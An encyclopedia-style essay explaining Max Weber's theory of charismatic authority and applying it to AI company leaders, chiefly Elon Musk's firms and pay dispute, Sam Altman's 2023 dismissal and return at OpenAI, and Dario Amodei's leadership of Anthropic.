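# Max Weber's charismatic authority applied to AI lab founders and the AI safety movement

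## Weber's three types of authority and the routinization of charisma

Charismatic authority is one of three kinds of authority that the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) described. People may obey a ruler out of custom, because the law gives the ruler's office the right to command, or because they believe the ruler has gifts that ordinary people lack. Weber took his word for the third kind, *charisma* ("gift of grace"), from early Christianity. Scholars and journalists have since used the idea to explain the hold of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis over the artificial intelligence companies they lead, and of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky over the AI safety movement.

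Weber's account is in *Economy and Society*, published in 1922 after his death. He discusses charisma twice, tersely in chapter III and more freely in a much later chapter that he drafted first. The wording differs, and some later disputes about what he meant stem from those differences.

### Authority, power and influence

Weber (1922) defined power as the chance of getting one's way in a social relationship despite resistance, whatever the basis for that chance (*The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English version of the book's first part). Almost anything can give a person this kind of power, so he used a narrower term, *Herrschaft*, for the probability that a given group of people will obey a given command. Some translators call this "domination". Weber was mostly interested in legitimate *Herrschaft*, usually called "authority" in English, which is the likelihood that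 people will obey commands they regard as legitimate.

For Weber, a bank with a monopoly has power over its customers but not authority, because they accept its terms only for lack of a better alternative. The bank would have authority over other banks if it could give them orders, supervise them, and expect compliance whatever the orders contained. Superiority in sport, discussion or erotic attractiveness gives a person influence but not authority, and even a salon can come very close to having authority without actually having it. A factory worker, by contrast, is under authority even though he signed his contract freely and can resign.

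In Weber's definition, a person obeys when he acts as if the command were reason enough, whatever he thinks of its content. A reader who changes careers because an essay convinced him has therefore been influenced, but this influence begins to look like authority if he would have changed careers on the author's word even without being convinced.

Weber recognized that some people obey without believing that their ruler is legitimate. They may feign loyalty, see no alternative, or act out of self-interest. But he claimed that habit, self-interest and personal affection, even together, cannot reliably sustain a system of command, so rulers always try to cultivate a belief in their legitimacy. They need this belief above all among the staff who carry out their commands because, as he observed, a chief is stronger than any one member of his staff but weaker than all of them together.

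### The three pure types

Weber's three types of authority are ideal types, which are deliberately pure models to compare with real cases. "Ideal" does not imply approval here. Real cases are nearly always mixed, but Weber didn't think this counted against the models, because sharp concepts at least let us identify which parts of an organisation come close to which type.

Under rational-legal authority, people obey an impersonal set of rules. They obey the person in charge only as the holder of an office, and only within the limits of that office. The staff are officials who get their posts through technical qualifications, earn fixed salaries and advance along a career path. They own neither their positions nor the equipment they work with, and they put their decisions in writing. One of Weber's examples is the Prussian administration, where single district presidents had replaced governing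 boards because the state needed quick, clear decisions. He considered large capitalist firms bureaucratic in the same sense.

Under traditional authority, people obey a person who is put in place by custom and bound by it. New rules have to be presented as old ones. The chief's staff are kinsmen, slaves, favourites or vassals, tied to him by personal loyalty, and their duties began as whatever tasks he gave them. In European royal households, for example, the marshal was at first in charge of the horses and later became a great officer.

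Under charismatic authority, people obey the leader himself because they trust in his revelation, heroism or example, and his staff are disciples or followers. Weber referred several times to Napoleon, whose "rule of genius" raised people of humble origin to thrones and high commands.

Napoleon's rule is also a good example of the types mixing, since his charismatic authority led directly to a very strict bureaucracy. Legal authority, in turn, has a trace of charisma, since persistent failure can ruin even a perfectly legal government. Weber's most useful remark for companies is about the top of the hierarchy. He wrote that the president of a large corporation is an official only in a formal sense, because the post requires no technical qualifications, and that an entrepreneur possesses his position much as a monarch does. The head of a bureaucracy is therefore never purely bureaucratic.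 The other element may simply be property rather than charisma, since a founder who controls the votes can command without anyone believing in his gifts.

### How charismatic authority works

Weber defines charisma as a quality that leads people to treat someone as having "supernatural, superhuman, or at least specifically exceptional powers". The final phrase matters most for modern cases because it includes generals, party leaders and intellectuals who claim no magic.

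Charismatic authority depends on recognition, the followers' acceptance of the leader as exceptional. The leader claims a mission and regards recognition as a duty of everyone who hears of it, not a favour. Weber wrote that no prophet ever thought his quality depended on what the masses felt about him, and war leaders have despised those who stayed at home even when service was voluntary. If two such leaders make competing claims, no rule can settle the dispute. They have to fight it out, and the loser is then considered to have been in the wrong from the start.

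Followers also want proof. Originally this meant a miracle; for a warlord it means victories, and for any leader it means above all that the people who trusted him do well. The Chinese emperor had to do public penance after floods, droughts and lost wars, and might have to abdicate, because such disasters showed that he lacked the necessary virtue. *Charismatic Kingship* (Weber, 1922), a passage from the longer chapter, adds that a warlord's charisma depends on the demand for it as well as on its results, so a long peace can end his authority just as a defeat can.

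A charismatic leader calls people to his staff for their devotion and the charismatic qualities he sees in them. They have no appointment, promotion, salary or fixed area of responsibility. There is no hierarchy, and the leader steps in whenever he thinks someone is not up to a task. He decides each case afresh, without statutes or precedents, in the spirit of the Gospel formula "It is written … but I say unto you".

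For Weber, pure charisma is foreign to routine, especially economic routine. Charismatic leaders of the pure type despise regular income from steady, calculated work. They may still want money, as warriors want booty and party leaders need funds, but they get it through plunder, begging or gifts, sometimes large gifts backed by foundations. The circle around the poet Stefan George, at least as he first intended it, was for people who could live on their own property.

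A charismatic leader has no office or custom to fall back on when success stops. If he fails for long, and especially if his followers do not benefit from his leadership, his authority is likely to disappear. Weber did not specify how long the failure must last. Anyone who applies the theory can therefore explain away a leader who survives a disaster by saying that the failure has not lasted long enough, so the prediction can be tested only if it is clear beforehand what the followers would count as failure.

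### Routinization

Weber thought that pure charisma exists only while a movement is starting. If the group outlasts its first enthusiasm, its authority becomes traditional, rational-legal, or a mix of both. He called this change the routinization of charisma.

Much of the pressure to routinize charisma comes from the people around the leader. Followers have an ideal interest in keeping the community and its cause going, and usually a material interest too. Both are stronger among the staff, who want families, a secure position and a livelihood. A small core will live on gifts for the sake of the mission, but most people eventually want to make a living from their calling, and Weber held that a movement would fall apart if they could not. So the staff turn tasks into paid posts and set conditions of entry, such as training and tests, although strictly speaking charisma can be awakened and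 tested but never taught. A genuine charismatic leader can resist such conditions, but a successor chosen by the staff cannot.

These interests come into the open when the leader dies or leaves. Weber listed six ways of finding a successor:

- Search. The followers look for a person with the right signs, as Tibetan Buddhists look for the child who will be the next Dalai Lama. The signs harden into a tradition.
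- Revelation. An oracle, a lot or a divine judgment picks the leader, and people come to trust the procedure, which is a step towards law.
- Designation by the leader, whose choice the followers then recognise. Roman magistrates originally took office in this way.
- Designation by the staff, with recognition by the community, as when the clergy chose a bishop. This is not an election in the modern sense. There is one right person, and the majority can be mistaken about who it is.
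- Heredity. The gift runs in the family, and the heir may have no personal charisma whatever.
- Ritual transfer, by anointing or the laying on of hands. This can produce charisma of office, a belief in exceptional quality that has moved from a person to a position.

Charisma of office separates an office's power from the merits of the person who holds it, and believers have fought over that separation for centuries. In the early church, only martyrs and ascetics, acting as individuals, could absolve mortal sins, but later any bishop or priest could. The Quakers used the word "hireling" for a preacher whose authority came only from his office.

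Weber contrasts the prophet, who claims a personal calling, with the priest, who serves an established organisation and has his authority from his place in it. Once a movement has regular revenues, its disciples become priests and its other followers become the laity who provide those revenues. Weber said that routinization goes beyond the succession, and that the more basic problem is adapting the staff to everyday conditions. An organisation with salaries and job grades is therefore already partly routinized, even if its founder is still in charge.

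Followers who once felt bound to recognize the leader may also come to think that their recognition makes him the leader. His position then depends on their support, and they can vote him out.

### Talent or status

*Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that charismatic authority is a social status that comes more from the followers' recognition than from the leader's magnetism, and that Weber thought so too. In everyday English, by contrast, charisma is a personal quality, and many kinds of people are said to have it. *Charisma*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that people apply the word to chief executives, salespeople, athletes and even race horses. *The Rise and Role of Charismatic Leaders* criticizes commentators for giving it to nearly every leader with popular appeal, when they once kept it for the likes of Gandhi, Lenin, Hitler and Roosevelt.

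Weber wrote in chapter III that the only thing of importance is how the followers actually regard the leader. In German, he defined charisma as a quality that *passes for* extraordinary (*geltende*). The older English translation loses this sense by describing the leader simply as "set apart from ordinary men". *Gender and charismatic power* (Joosse and Willey, 2020) quotes the later translation by Guenther Roth and Claus Wittich, in which the leader "is considered extraordinary".

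Other passages sound more like a theory of talent. In the older draft, Weber wrote of "natural" leaders and of legitimacy that comes from personal strength. Joosse and Willey count eighteen people he named as examples of charisma, all men, and show how often he illustrated it with warriors, hunters and wild animals. They consider this picture of manly force a leftover of custom and think the theory would be better without it. In *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, Barisione also finds in Weber's work the idea that certain situations activate charisma and that it can reside in institutions, rituals and roles as well as in individuals.

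On balance the text supports the status reading, but followers cannot keep conferring the status on just anybody, because they want proof in the form of results, which usually take ability or luck. Talent can therefore be a cause of charismatic authority, but it is not part of the definition. A leader's brilliance is weak evidence of such authority, which depends on whether the people under him believe in that brilliance and obey because of it. This answers much of the complaint, recorded in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, that Weber's charismatic prophet belongs to a "Great Man" theory of history.

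Weber used the term neutrally. He applied it to berserk warriors, shamans, the Bavarian revolutionary Kurt Eisner, and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a sophisticated swindler. He put them on the same level as the greatest heroes and saviours. Calling someone a charismatic leader in his sense does not imply that the person runs a cult or a fraud, or that the followers are wrong. Writers who call a company a cult, or its head a prophet, may mean it as an accusation or a joke, and may not have a theory of authority in mind.

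### Five questions for particular cases

1. Do people obey the person or the office? If a successor with the same title could give the same orders and get the same response, the authority is rational-legal.
2. Do they think the person exceptional? Respect for competence is not enough. They have to believe that he can do what other qualified people cannot.
3. Does the authority rise and fall with success? An official who has a bad year keeps his powers until somebody removes him by the rules, whereas a charismatic leader loses his hold as belief drains away.
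4. Do the staff stay out of devotion, or for pay and a career? Weber expected both motives in most organisations, so the best evidence comes from moments when they conflict.
5. What would happen on the leader's departure? A bureaucracy fills the vacancy. A charismatic following has to find an heir, turn the gift into an office, or break up.

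## Elon Musk: charisma against routine

Elon Musk leads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI, and bought the social network Twitter, now X, in 2022. Several scholars have used Weber's ideas about charisma to explain his influence over staff, investors and admirers. Most of their evidence comes from Tesla and Twitter, which differ from his AI company, xAI, in ways that matter for the theory.

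### A prophet in a priest's job

In *The Cult of the Founders*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) argued that Musk was running Twitter badly because he was a cult leader trying to manage a church hierarchy. "Cult" is partly a joke, but the argument rests on Weber's contrast between prophet and priest. A large movement needs administration as well as zeal to hold it together, and prophets hate administrative work.

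In Farrell's view, Musk played the prophet very well for a long time. He got enormous effort out of a devoted inner circle and persuaded people that his arbitrary changes of policy were inspired. At Twitter, he had to deal with users who mostly did not believe in him and advertisers who wanted orderly, predictable rules. When the rules stopped him from retaliating against an enemy, he changed them. After a government lawyer questioned him under oath like any other chief executive, Musk tried to get the man fired from his law firm.

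Farrell guessed that so many other founders cheered the takeover because they were disappointed prophets too. They had expected to remake the world but had ended up with memos, personnel departments and employees who did not share their values, and Musk was promising to get rid of all that.

Farrell called the theory "half-developed" and said he was not completely convinced by it. Its biggest difficulty is Tesla, which had nearly 100,000 employees at the end of 2021, along with factories, regulators and many customers who cared only about the car. If prophets cannot run large organisations, Tesla should have struggled as Twitter did. Perhaps other managers did the priests' work there, or perhaps Musk copes with routine when it produces something he can inspect and fix, but Farrell's essay does not settle which.

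His guess about the other founders has better support. *'Founder as Victim, Founder as God'* (Ibled, 2025) examines almost twenty years of speeches, essays, interviews and posts by Musk and by Peter Thiel, the investor whose start-up merged with Musk's to become PayPal. Thiel told Stanford students in 2012 that a start-up works best under a "king-like founder" who can do more than a democratic ruler. He has described politics as static and bureaucratic, and founders as abnormal people who combine opposite extremes, such as insider and outsider. Musk performs more than Thiel and theorises less, though he has compared new technology to magic that would once have got its maker burned at the stake.

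Both men also present the founder as a persecuted figure. Ibled uses Freud and Lacan to argue that this fear of persecution belongs to the same fantasy as the grandeur. Her argument is hard to check because she infers hidden anxieties from published words, and she grants that the two men curate their material and may not believe what they promote. She does show that they claim a special right to lead, but charismatic authority in Weber's theory also requires followers who accept the claim.

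### The test in government

Shortly before the US election of November 2024, Farrell reissued his essay in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, as *The cult of the founders*. He wrote that people who can drive an elite team into a frenzy of work are likely to be terrible at managing complex systems of rules. He predicted that the government would come to resemble Twitter if Musk got a role in it. Musk would try to blow up the system, trusting that something better would emerge, and would shrug when it did not.

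In January 2025 Musk took charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which advised the president directly and was supposed to help cut $500 billion from the federal budget. He did not need Senate confirmation. The sociologist Randall Collins (2025), in *Elon Musk's Management Style*, noticed in February that DOGE was using much the same tactics as the Twitter takeover. He doubted that they would work in government, because efficiency is not its main purpose and the American system has courts and competing powers so that no single faction can override all the others.

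Musk left at the end of May, and federal spending rose that fiscal year. In *What would Muskism be without Musk?* (Programmable Mutter, June 2026), Farrell described DOGE as a chaotic removal of core government functions, often prompted by whatever had just appeared in Musk's social media feed. Farrell was judging his own prediction, but it does seem to have been roughly right about both the method and the result. The result is weaker evidence for the theory behind the prediction, because almost anyone who tried to cut that much in a few months, largely without Congress, would have failed, including a leader skilled at institutional routine.

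### Followers at work and online

Collins is mainly interested in the people who work for Musk. He thinks intelligence explains little of Musk's success, because millions of people are as clever. He gives more weight to "emotional energy", a combination of enthusiasm for hard work, confidence and initiative, which Musk has and spreads face to face. During Tesla's production crisis, Musk moved his desk to the factory floor and, with his engineers, checked every robot to see whether a person could do its job better. Before a crucial SpaceX launch, an engineer climbed up the rocket with a hair dryer to dry a wet antenna. Collins describes Musk as a poor public speaker and no extrovert, whose charisma works in small groups of like-minded engineers and doesn't depend on crowds.

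Collins draws his cases from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, and the most useful one for Weber's theory comes from Twitter. Musk fired half the staff, then gave the rest until the next day to sign up for "extremely hardcore" work or leave with three months' pay. Almost 70% signed up, but the figure doesn't show how many were believers and how many needed the job, because everyone who signed up also kept their salary. Ibled quotes a former employee, from an earlier biography, who compared Musk's workers to ammunition, used until exhausted and then thrown away, and suspected that he meant to keep the others scared.

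Collins expects any organisation to settle into routine or burn out after some years, and suggests this may be why Musk keeps starting new ventures. A leader who keeps starting companies could stay in the charismatic phase for decades while each company in turn settles into routine.

Musk's admirers outside his companies take no orders from him, but some have put money into Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke and that he promoted on Twitter. In *'To the moon!'*, a study of Dogecoin, Zelinsky (2024) found Weber's economy of gifts and booty in Musk's performances and his admirers' online activity. Believers saw his involvement as a gift to their community or as a bounty hunter's feat, and either way it raised his standing with them. This extends Weber's economic argument, although buying a coin because Musk likes it is closer to influence than to obedience.

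Busón Buesa (2026), in *Prophets of the Algorithm*, used text mining and close reading to study 76,800 YouTube comments on Musk's interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan. He found clusters of comments that treated Musk as an authority on technology and on what is true, often in terms of salvation. So recognition, in Weber's sense, exists on some scale. But people who comment on a Musk interview are a self-selected group, and their comments cannot show what they would do at his command.

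Madsen (2025), in *Algorithmic Charisma Under Strain*, tried to cover the whole career. He followed Musk's image from 2008 to 2025 through press reports, interviews, biographies, company statements and social media, concentrating on the episodes that drew most attention. He set out to interpret and did not measure anything. He divides the story into four phases:

- Myth construction. Tesla's first car, SpaceX's early flights and Musk's rescue of Tesla with his own money made him a hero.
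- Polarization and institutionalization. His companies grew, and episodes such as his 2018 "funding secured" tweet, which brought in the regulators, split his audience.
- Charismatic decay. From 2020, fights over COVID rules and erratic behaviour online wore down the heroic image.
- Symbolic reconfiguration. After he bought Twitter he kept a narrower, more political and more intense following.

Madsen attributes Musk's survival to "algorithmic charisma". Social media platforms reward controversy with visibility, and likes, shares and views then stand in for legitimacy, so a scandal that should have ended a leader's authority can help sustain it. But attention is not the same as recognition, since people who detest Musk share his posts too. He also owns one of the platforms, and Farrell reports that he had its engineers push his posts at users, so some of his visibility comes from ownership.

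Madsen's dates are also awkward. He has the decay beginning in 2020, but Tesla's value rose from about $50 billion at the end of 2017 to more than $1 trillion at the end of 2021. For shareholders, that was the best proof yet of Musk's gift. Madsen also places the Dogecoin promotion of 2021 in the phase of decay, while Zelinsky found that it strengthened Musk's authority among believers. Both could be right if Musk was losing the general public while tightening his hold on his followers, but Weber's theory is about the followers.

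### The Tesla pay case

The dispute over Musk's pay is the best-documented case of people deciding what he was worth to them. In 2018 Tesla's board offered him options on up to 12% of the company. He would earn 1% each time its market value rose by $50 billion, provided Tesla also met a revenue or profit target. The plan was worth up to $55.8 billion, about 250 times the median plan at comparable companies. Excluding Musk and his brother, shareholders cast 73% of their votes in favour, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Court Applies Traditional Entire Fairness Standard to Large Equity Award* (2024).

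In January 2024, after a shareholder sued, the Delaware judge Kathaleen McCormick (2024) cancelled the plan in *Tornetta v. Musk*. Musk owned only 21.9% of Tesla, so she had to explain how he could have controlled the decision. She pointed to his positions in the company, his close ties to the directors, his domination of the process and his status as a "Superstar CEO". Keilty (2025) explains in *Starstruck* that the term means someone who directors, investors and markets believe makes a unique contribution to a company's value, which is very close to what Weber called recognition.

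In McCormick's court, the chair of the pay committee, who had known Musk for 15 years, testified that the two had not been on different sides in the pay talks. The go-between was Tesla's top lawyer, who had handled Musk's divorce and was moved to tears by his admiration for Musk while testifying. The board never asked whether it needed the plan to keep Musk, although his existing shares already earned him more than $10 billion for every $50 billion that Tesla gained in value. McCormick thought the directors had been carried away by talk of an "all upside" deal, or were "perhaps starry eyed".

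Spoelstra, in *The 56-billion-dollar question*, took up those words and suggested that Weber might have called Musk's leadership charismatic. Writing for The Conversation, he said that heroic chief executives such as Lee Iacocca at Chrysler and Jack Welch at General Electric were in fashion from the late 1970s until scandals such as Enron's collapse in the early 2000s. In his account, the technology boom after 2008 brought them back, helped by a public that was worried about climate change, war and the economy and wanted saviours.

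The boardroom fits Weber's theory less well. Several directors were Musk's friends or business partners, and a director might say yes to a friend of 20 years without being a disciple. The lawyer's tears and Musk's attitude to the money are better evidence of charisma than anything in the committee's minutes. Musk wanted the money for colonising Mars, and McCormick accepted that he was sincere. This makes him more like Weber's warrior, who takes booty for the cause, than a salaried manager.

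Tesla put the plan to shareholders again with fuller disclosure, and they approved it by a strong majority. McCormick again refused to uphold it, mainly on procedural grounds. In November 2025 shareholders approved a new plan worth up to about $1 trillion. A month later the Delaware Supreme Court restored the 2018 plan, by then worth more than $100 billion, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*. O'Connell (2025) reports in *Current Month (December 2025)* that the justices had "varying views" on whether anyone had done wrong. They agreed only that cancelling the plan was the wrong remedy, and neither endorsed nor rejected McCormick's account of Musk's control.

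Shareholders who knew what the court had found may have repeatedly voted to pay Musk because they recognized his charisma, or because they wanted to protect the share price. A shareholder who thinks nothing special of Musk might still vote to pay him if enough other investors believe in him that the price would fall without him. Both kinds of shareholder have reason to vote the same way as long as the shares do well, and only a long slump would lead them to vote differently.

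### Muskism without charisma

Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff think there is too much talk about Musk's personality. In Boston University's *Quinn Slobodian on Understanding Muskism and the Politics of Tech Power*, Slobodian says their book *Muskism* (2026) began with the question of why investors kept rewarding someone who behaved so erratically. They follow the example of social scientists who moved from Henry Ford to "Fordism", a whole system of production and social life. They argue that Muskism promises sovereignty through technology but creates dependence on private owners. They see Musk as a symptom of decades in which governments dismantled redistribution, loosened regulation and let a few rich people gain enormous political influence.

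Weber's distinction between power and authority does much to support this view. When a senior Pentagon official had to plead with Musk to let Ukraine use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, he was like Weber's bank customers. He depended on Musk whether or not he thought him exceptional, because he had no alternative.

Farrell agrees that the analysis has to move beyond Musk's personality, and asks what Muskism would look like without him. He also suspects Muskism is more fragile than it seems, because the factories, the ideology and the alliance with the state fit together badly. For example, Tesla's plants in China and Europe leave Musk exposed to governments that distrust Washington. Farrell thinks nobody really believes SpaceX's promises to investors, but many people will go along with them as long as others do. If so, some of the apparent faith in Musk is a bet on other people's faith,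 and Weber would not have expected such support to last.

Still, dependence can't explain why a company lawyer wept, or why Dogecoin holders thanked Musk for a gift. Weber's account explains the inner circle and the fans better than Slobodian and Tarnoff's, which is the better account of governments and customers.

### What carries over to xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX took it over early in 2026. It became SpaceXAI in July, a month after SpaceX sold shares to the public (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Musk holds about 39% of SpaceX's shares and about 70% of the votes, according to *特斯拉与SpaceX合并再进一步*, a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts his share of the votes at 84%. Either way, nobody can outvote him. He needed other shareholders at Tesla, where he has about 20%, to believe in him or at least find him useful, but he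 can give orders at SpaceXAI by right of ownership.

The research on Musk's staff should apply better to AI labs, since a young lab has a lot in common with the early SpaceX that Collins describes. Farrell's theory suggests a brilliant start, then trouble with customers who want a predictable product, but xAI's start was less impressive. More than half of the eleven people who founded it with Musk had left by February 2026. In March, Musk said that Grok, its chatbot, had to be rebuilt from the foundations, according to PCWPlus' *Névleg is összeolvadt a SpaceX és az xAi*. The departures make it harder to see the founding team as disciples, but they don't prove a loss of faith, since AI researchers leave companies for many reasons, including very high pay at rivals.

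Merger talks between Tesla and SpaceX in late 2026 again tested Musk's hold over directors. Analysts at HSBC thought that control was a key motive for Musk and that he would have about 60% of the votes in the combined company. Five directors with long-standing ties to him led the talks, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉与SpaceX合并新进展，五名谈判董事曝光* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. One of them, Tesla's chair Robyn Denholm, had been a defendant in the pay case. Betz (2026) reported in *Tesla, SpaceX end talks to combine companies over core disagreement* that the talks ended in December because the two sides could not agree on valuation and terms. In 2018 Tesla's directors had hardly bargained with Musk. Unless he had lost interest in the merger himself, directors with similar ties to him were now willing to let a deal he wanted fail over the price.

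## Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis: personal authority and company rules

Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but has nothing like Musk's block of votes at SpaceXAI. He has often said that he has no direct stake in the company. In court in 2026 he confirmed only an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss him and did so in November 2023, but he returned five days later. Because he had no shares to give him control, his return is a clearer test of personal authority than most of Musk's career.

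### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2019 it set up a company under the non-profit to take investors' money. The non-profit's board stayed in charge of both. Altman testified that he and others had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control artificial general intelligence (Newsday, 2026). Altman, whom Musk was suing, also recalled that Musk wanted control of a planned for-profit arm in 2017. When the co-founders asked what would happen to that control when he died, Musk said he might pass it on to his children. That would have been hereditary succession, one of Weber's six methods of succession.

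On Friday, 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors fired Altman, apparently over a video call, according to a timeline by the journalist Max Read. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Fortune (2023) reported that the company told staff the cause was a "breakdown in communications", not malfeasance. Greg Brockman, whom the board also removed as chairman, quit as president, and three senior researchers followed him almost immediately.

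Altman had plenty of leverage, although The Daily Beast thought he had little because he owned no direct stake. Within days of his dismissal, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees (91%) threatened to leave unless he came back, according to *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025). They said they would follow him and Brockman to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Those who signed their letter included Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. The directors tried a second interim chief executive and then gave in. Altman returned on 22 November, and Adam D'Angelo was the only director who had fired him to stay on the new board.

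This was a failure of rational-legal authority. The directors held the proper office and gave a lawful order, but the staff did not accept that as enough reason to work for someone else. Foley & Lardner, a law firm that reviewed the affair for founders, boards and investors, concluded that Altman held the real power despite the board's legal power. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's public language, treats his reinstatement as evidence that governance open to pressure or capture is unsound.

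The board's loss of authority does not prove that Altman had charismatic authority. He was out of office, so the staff were not carrying out his orders, and they may have backed him for their own reasons. He may also have encouraged them. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors, testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees about an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

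### Devotion or shares

Two other people held Altman's title that week and neither could get the staff to accept the change, which suggests that his authority was charismatic. Murati's tenure is weaker evidence, because she joined the revolt herself, so nobody had to choose between her orders and Altman's wishes.

The case that money motivated the employees is at least as strong as the case for charisma. When the board dismissed Altman, employees were about to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. They had few other ways to turn those shares into cash. The dismissal derailed the sale, and Altman's return rescued it. Microsoft's interest also made signing the letter less risky, because employees who carried out their threat to leave could expect a job. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, denied demanding Altman's return but testified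 that he had made plans to hire Altman and other staff if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Foley & Lardner mention both "a charismatic leader" and the share sale as possible causes without choosing between them, and use "charismatic" in its everyday sense.

Weber expected a leader's staff to be moved by both devotion and material interest. His theory makes the two hard to separate, because it treats the followers' well-being as proof of the leader's gift. The $86 billion valuation was such proof to employees who already believed in Altman. Others might still have signed the letter because Thrive's investors believed in him, much as a Tesla shareholder might vote for Musk's pay to protect the share price.

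The best evidence would have come from the board guaranteeing staff the same sale at the same price under a new chief executive. Money would explain the letter if most people had then gone back to work, while devotion would explain it if they had given up the sale and followed Altman to a poorer company. Since the staff were never offered that choice, it would help to compare employees who had a lot of shares to sell with new recruits who had hardly any, or to know who signed before it was clear that nearly everybody would.

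The resignations on the first day are the strongest sign of personal loyalty, because Brockman and the three researchers left before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, though researchers of their standing could expect to find work anywhere. Sutskever's signature is evidence against reading the signatures as devotion to Altman. He had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year and had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He probably signed for a reason other than faith in Altman, perhaps to save the company.

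A smaller revolt in the same week had no fortune at stake and no obvious charismatic leader. Economist Writing Every Day's *OpenAI, IZA, and The Limits of Formal Power* describes how the board of IZA, a German non-profit with a worldwide network of labour economists, planned a merger with another institute. The board chose the other institute's unpopular head, Armin Falk, to run the combined body instead of IZA's well-liked Simon Jaeger. Hundreds of affiliated researchers threatened to quit, and Falk withdrew. They were not employees, so they had less to lose by quitting than OpenAI's staff did. Still, the case suggests that an unpopular decision and a shared online document can be enough to start a revolt.

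OpenAI's board also explained itself badly. It never persuaded executives and employees that Altman should go, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the journalist Keach Hagey. Most of those who signed probably did so because of money and the board's unexplained order, and some out of loyalty to Altman. Whatever their motives, OpenAI's staff had more or less elected their chief executive, which resembles a late stage in Weber's account, when followers come to think that their recognition makes the leader.

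### What the directors said under oath

The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith*, written before Altman returned, called his dismissal a "religious schism" between people who wanted to build AI quickly and people who feared going too far. The article often mentions popes, seers and high priests but does not use Weber's or any other theory of authority.

The directors themselves gave a more mundane account in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Helen Toner attributed the firing to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to a single cause. McCauley described repeated crises and a "toxic culture" in which other people copied his dishonesty. Murati said that Altman told different people opposite things and was "creating chaos", according to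 Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and denied trying to deceive the board. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported, but the outcome did not depend on whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

Weber would expect a charismatic leader to resist oversight, but many salaried executives resist it too. These witnesses had worked closely with Altman and don't sound like disciples, although Musk's lawyers had good reason to call Altman's critics to testify.

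Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of advanced AI, told the same court that OpenAI's mission had attracted her. She left after the company dissolved her team in 2024. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) lists the senior figures Sutskever, Murati, John Schulman and Lilian Weng among those who left that year. People like Campbell are devoted to a cause, so they may leave a leader who seems to drift from it, even if he keeps his post.

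In a short blog post, *Successful people*, Altman passed on a saying he had heard from the technology executive Qi Lu, that "the most successful people create religions". He added that the most successful founders are on a mission to create "something closer to a religion", and that a company turns out to be the easiest way to do it. According to *Karen Hao on Sam Altman*, the journalist Karen Hao dates the post to 2013, two years before OpenAI existed, and opens her book with the saying.

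In the post, Altman was explaining why big companies rarely come from a change of business idea, not setting out a plan. He wrote about purpose, which is only one part of Weber's picture of a charismatic leader, and did not mention followers or obedience.

OpenAI's board now has more rules it can use to oversee management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded the safety policies of twelve AI developers, gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight of risk, the joint highest score. A committee of directors can demand reports from management, and the board can reverse management's decisions. However, the old board had the right to dismiss Altman and could not enforce the dismissal.

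### Amodei's talks and essays

Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and five colleagues, and they founded Anthropic. In August 2026 The Information published *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley*. It opens with a meeting at which a director suggested a charm offensive about AI's benefits, such as new drugs. Amodei refused because "the stakes here are more existential", and Anthropic later ran a television commercial that showed a row of tombstones. According to the article, he has largely ignored business precedent and advice from outside a tight inner circle, which has frustrated some investors.

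Weber's charismatic leader also ignores precedent and rules through close associates. Many confident chief executives of successful companies do the same, and Anthropic was extremely successful.

Amodei's talks to the staff are better evidence, because they concern the people who work under him. Every two weeks he speaks to the company for an hour, from a document of three or four pages, about products, geopolitics and the AI industry. The talk is called a "Dario Vision Quest", a name he at first resisted because it sounded psychedelic. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, reports that a large fraction of the company attends, and that Amodei spends a third or more of his working time on culture. His preaching is a scheduled part of holding the company together, which is work that Farrell's prophets hate.

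Amodei says he wants everyone to have faith that their colleagues are there "for the right reason". This is faith in a mission and in one another, not necessarily in Amodei. In the same month, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards. It blamed competition and a lack of regulation. The reporting does not show whether employees accepted the change because those reasons convinced them or because it came from Amodei.

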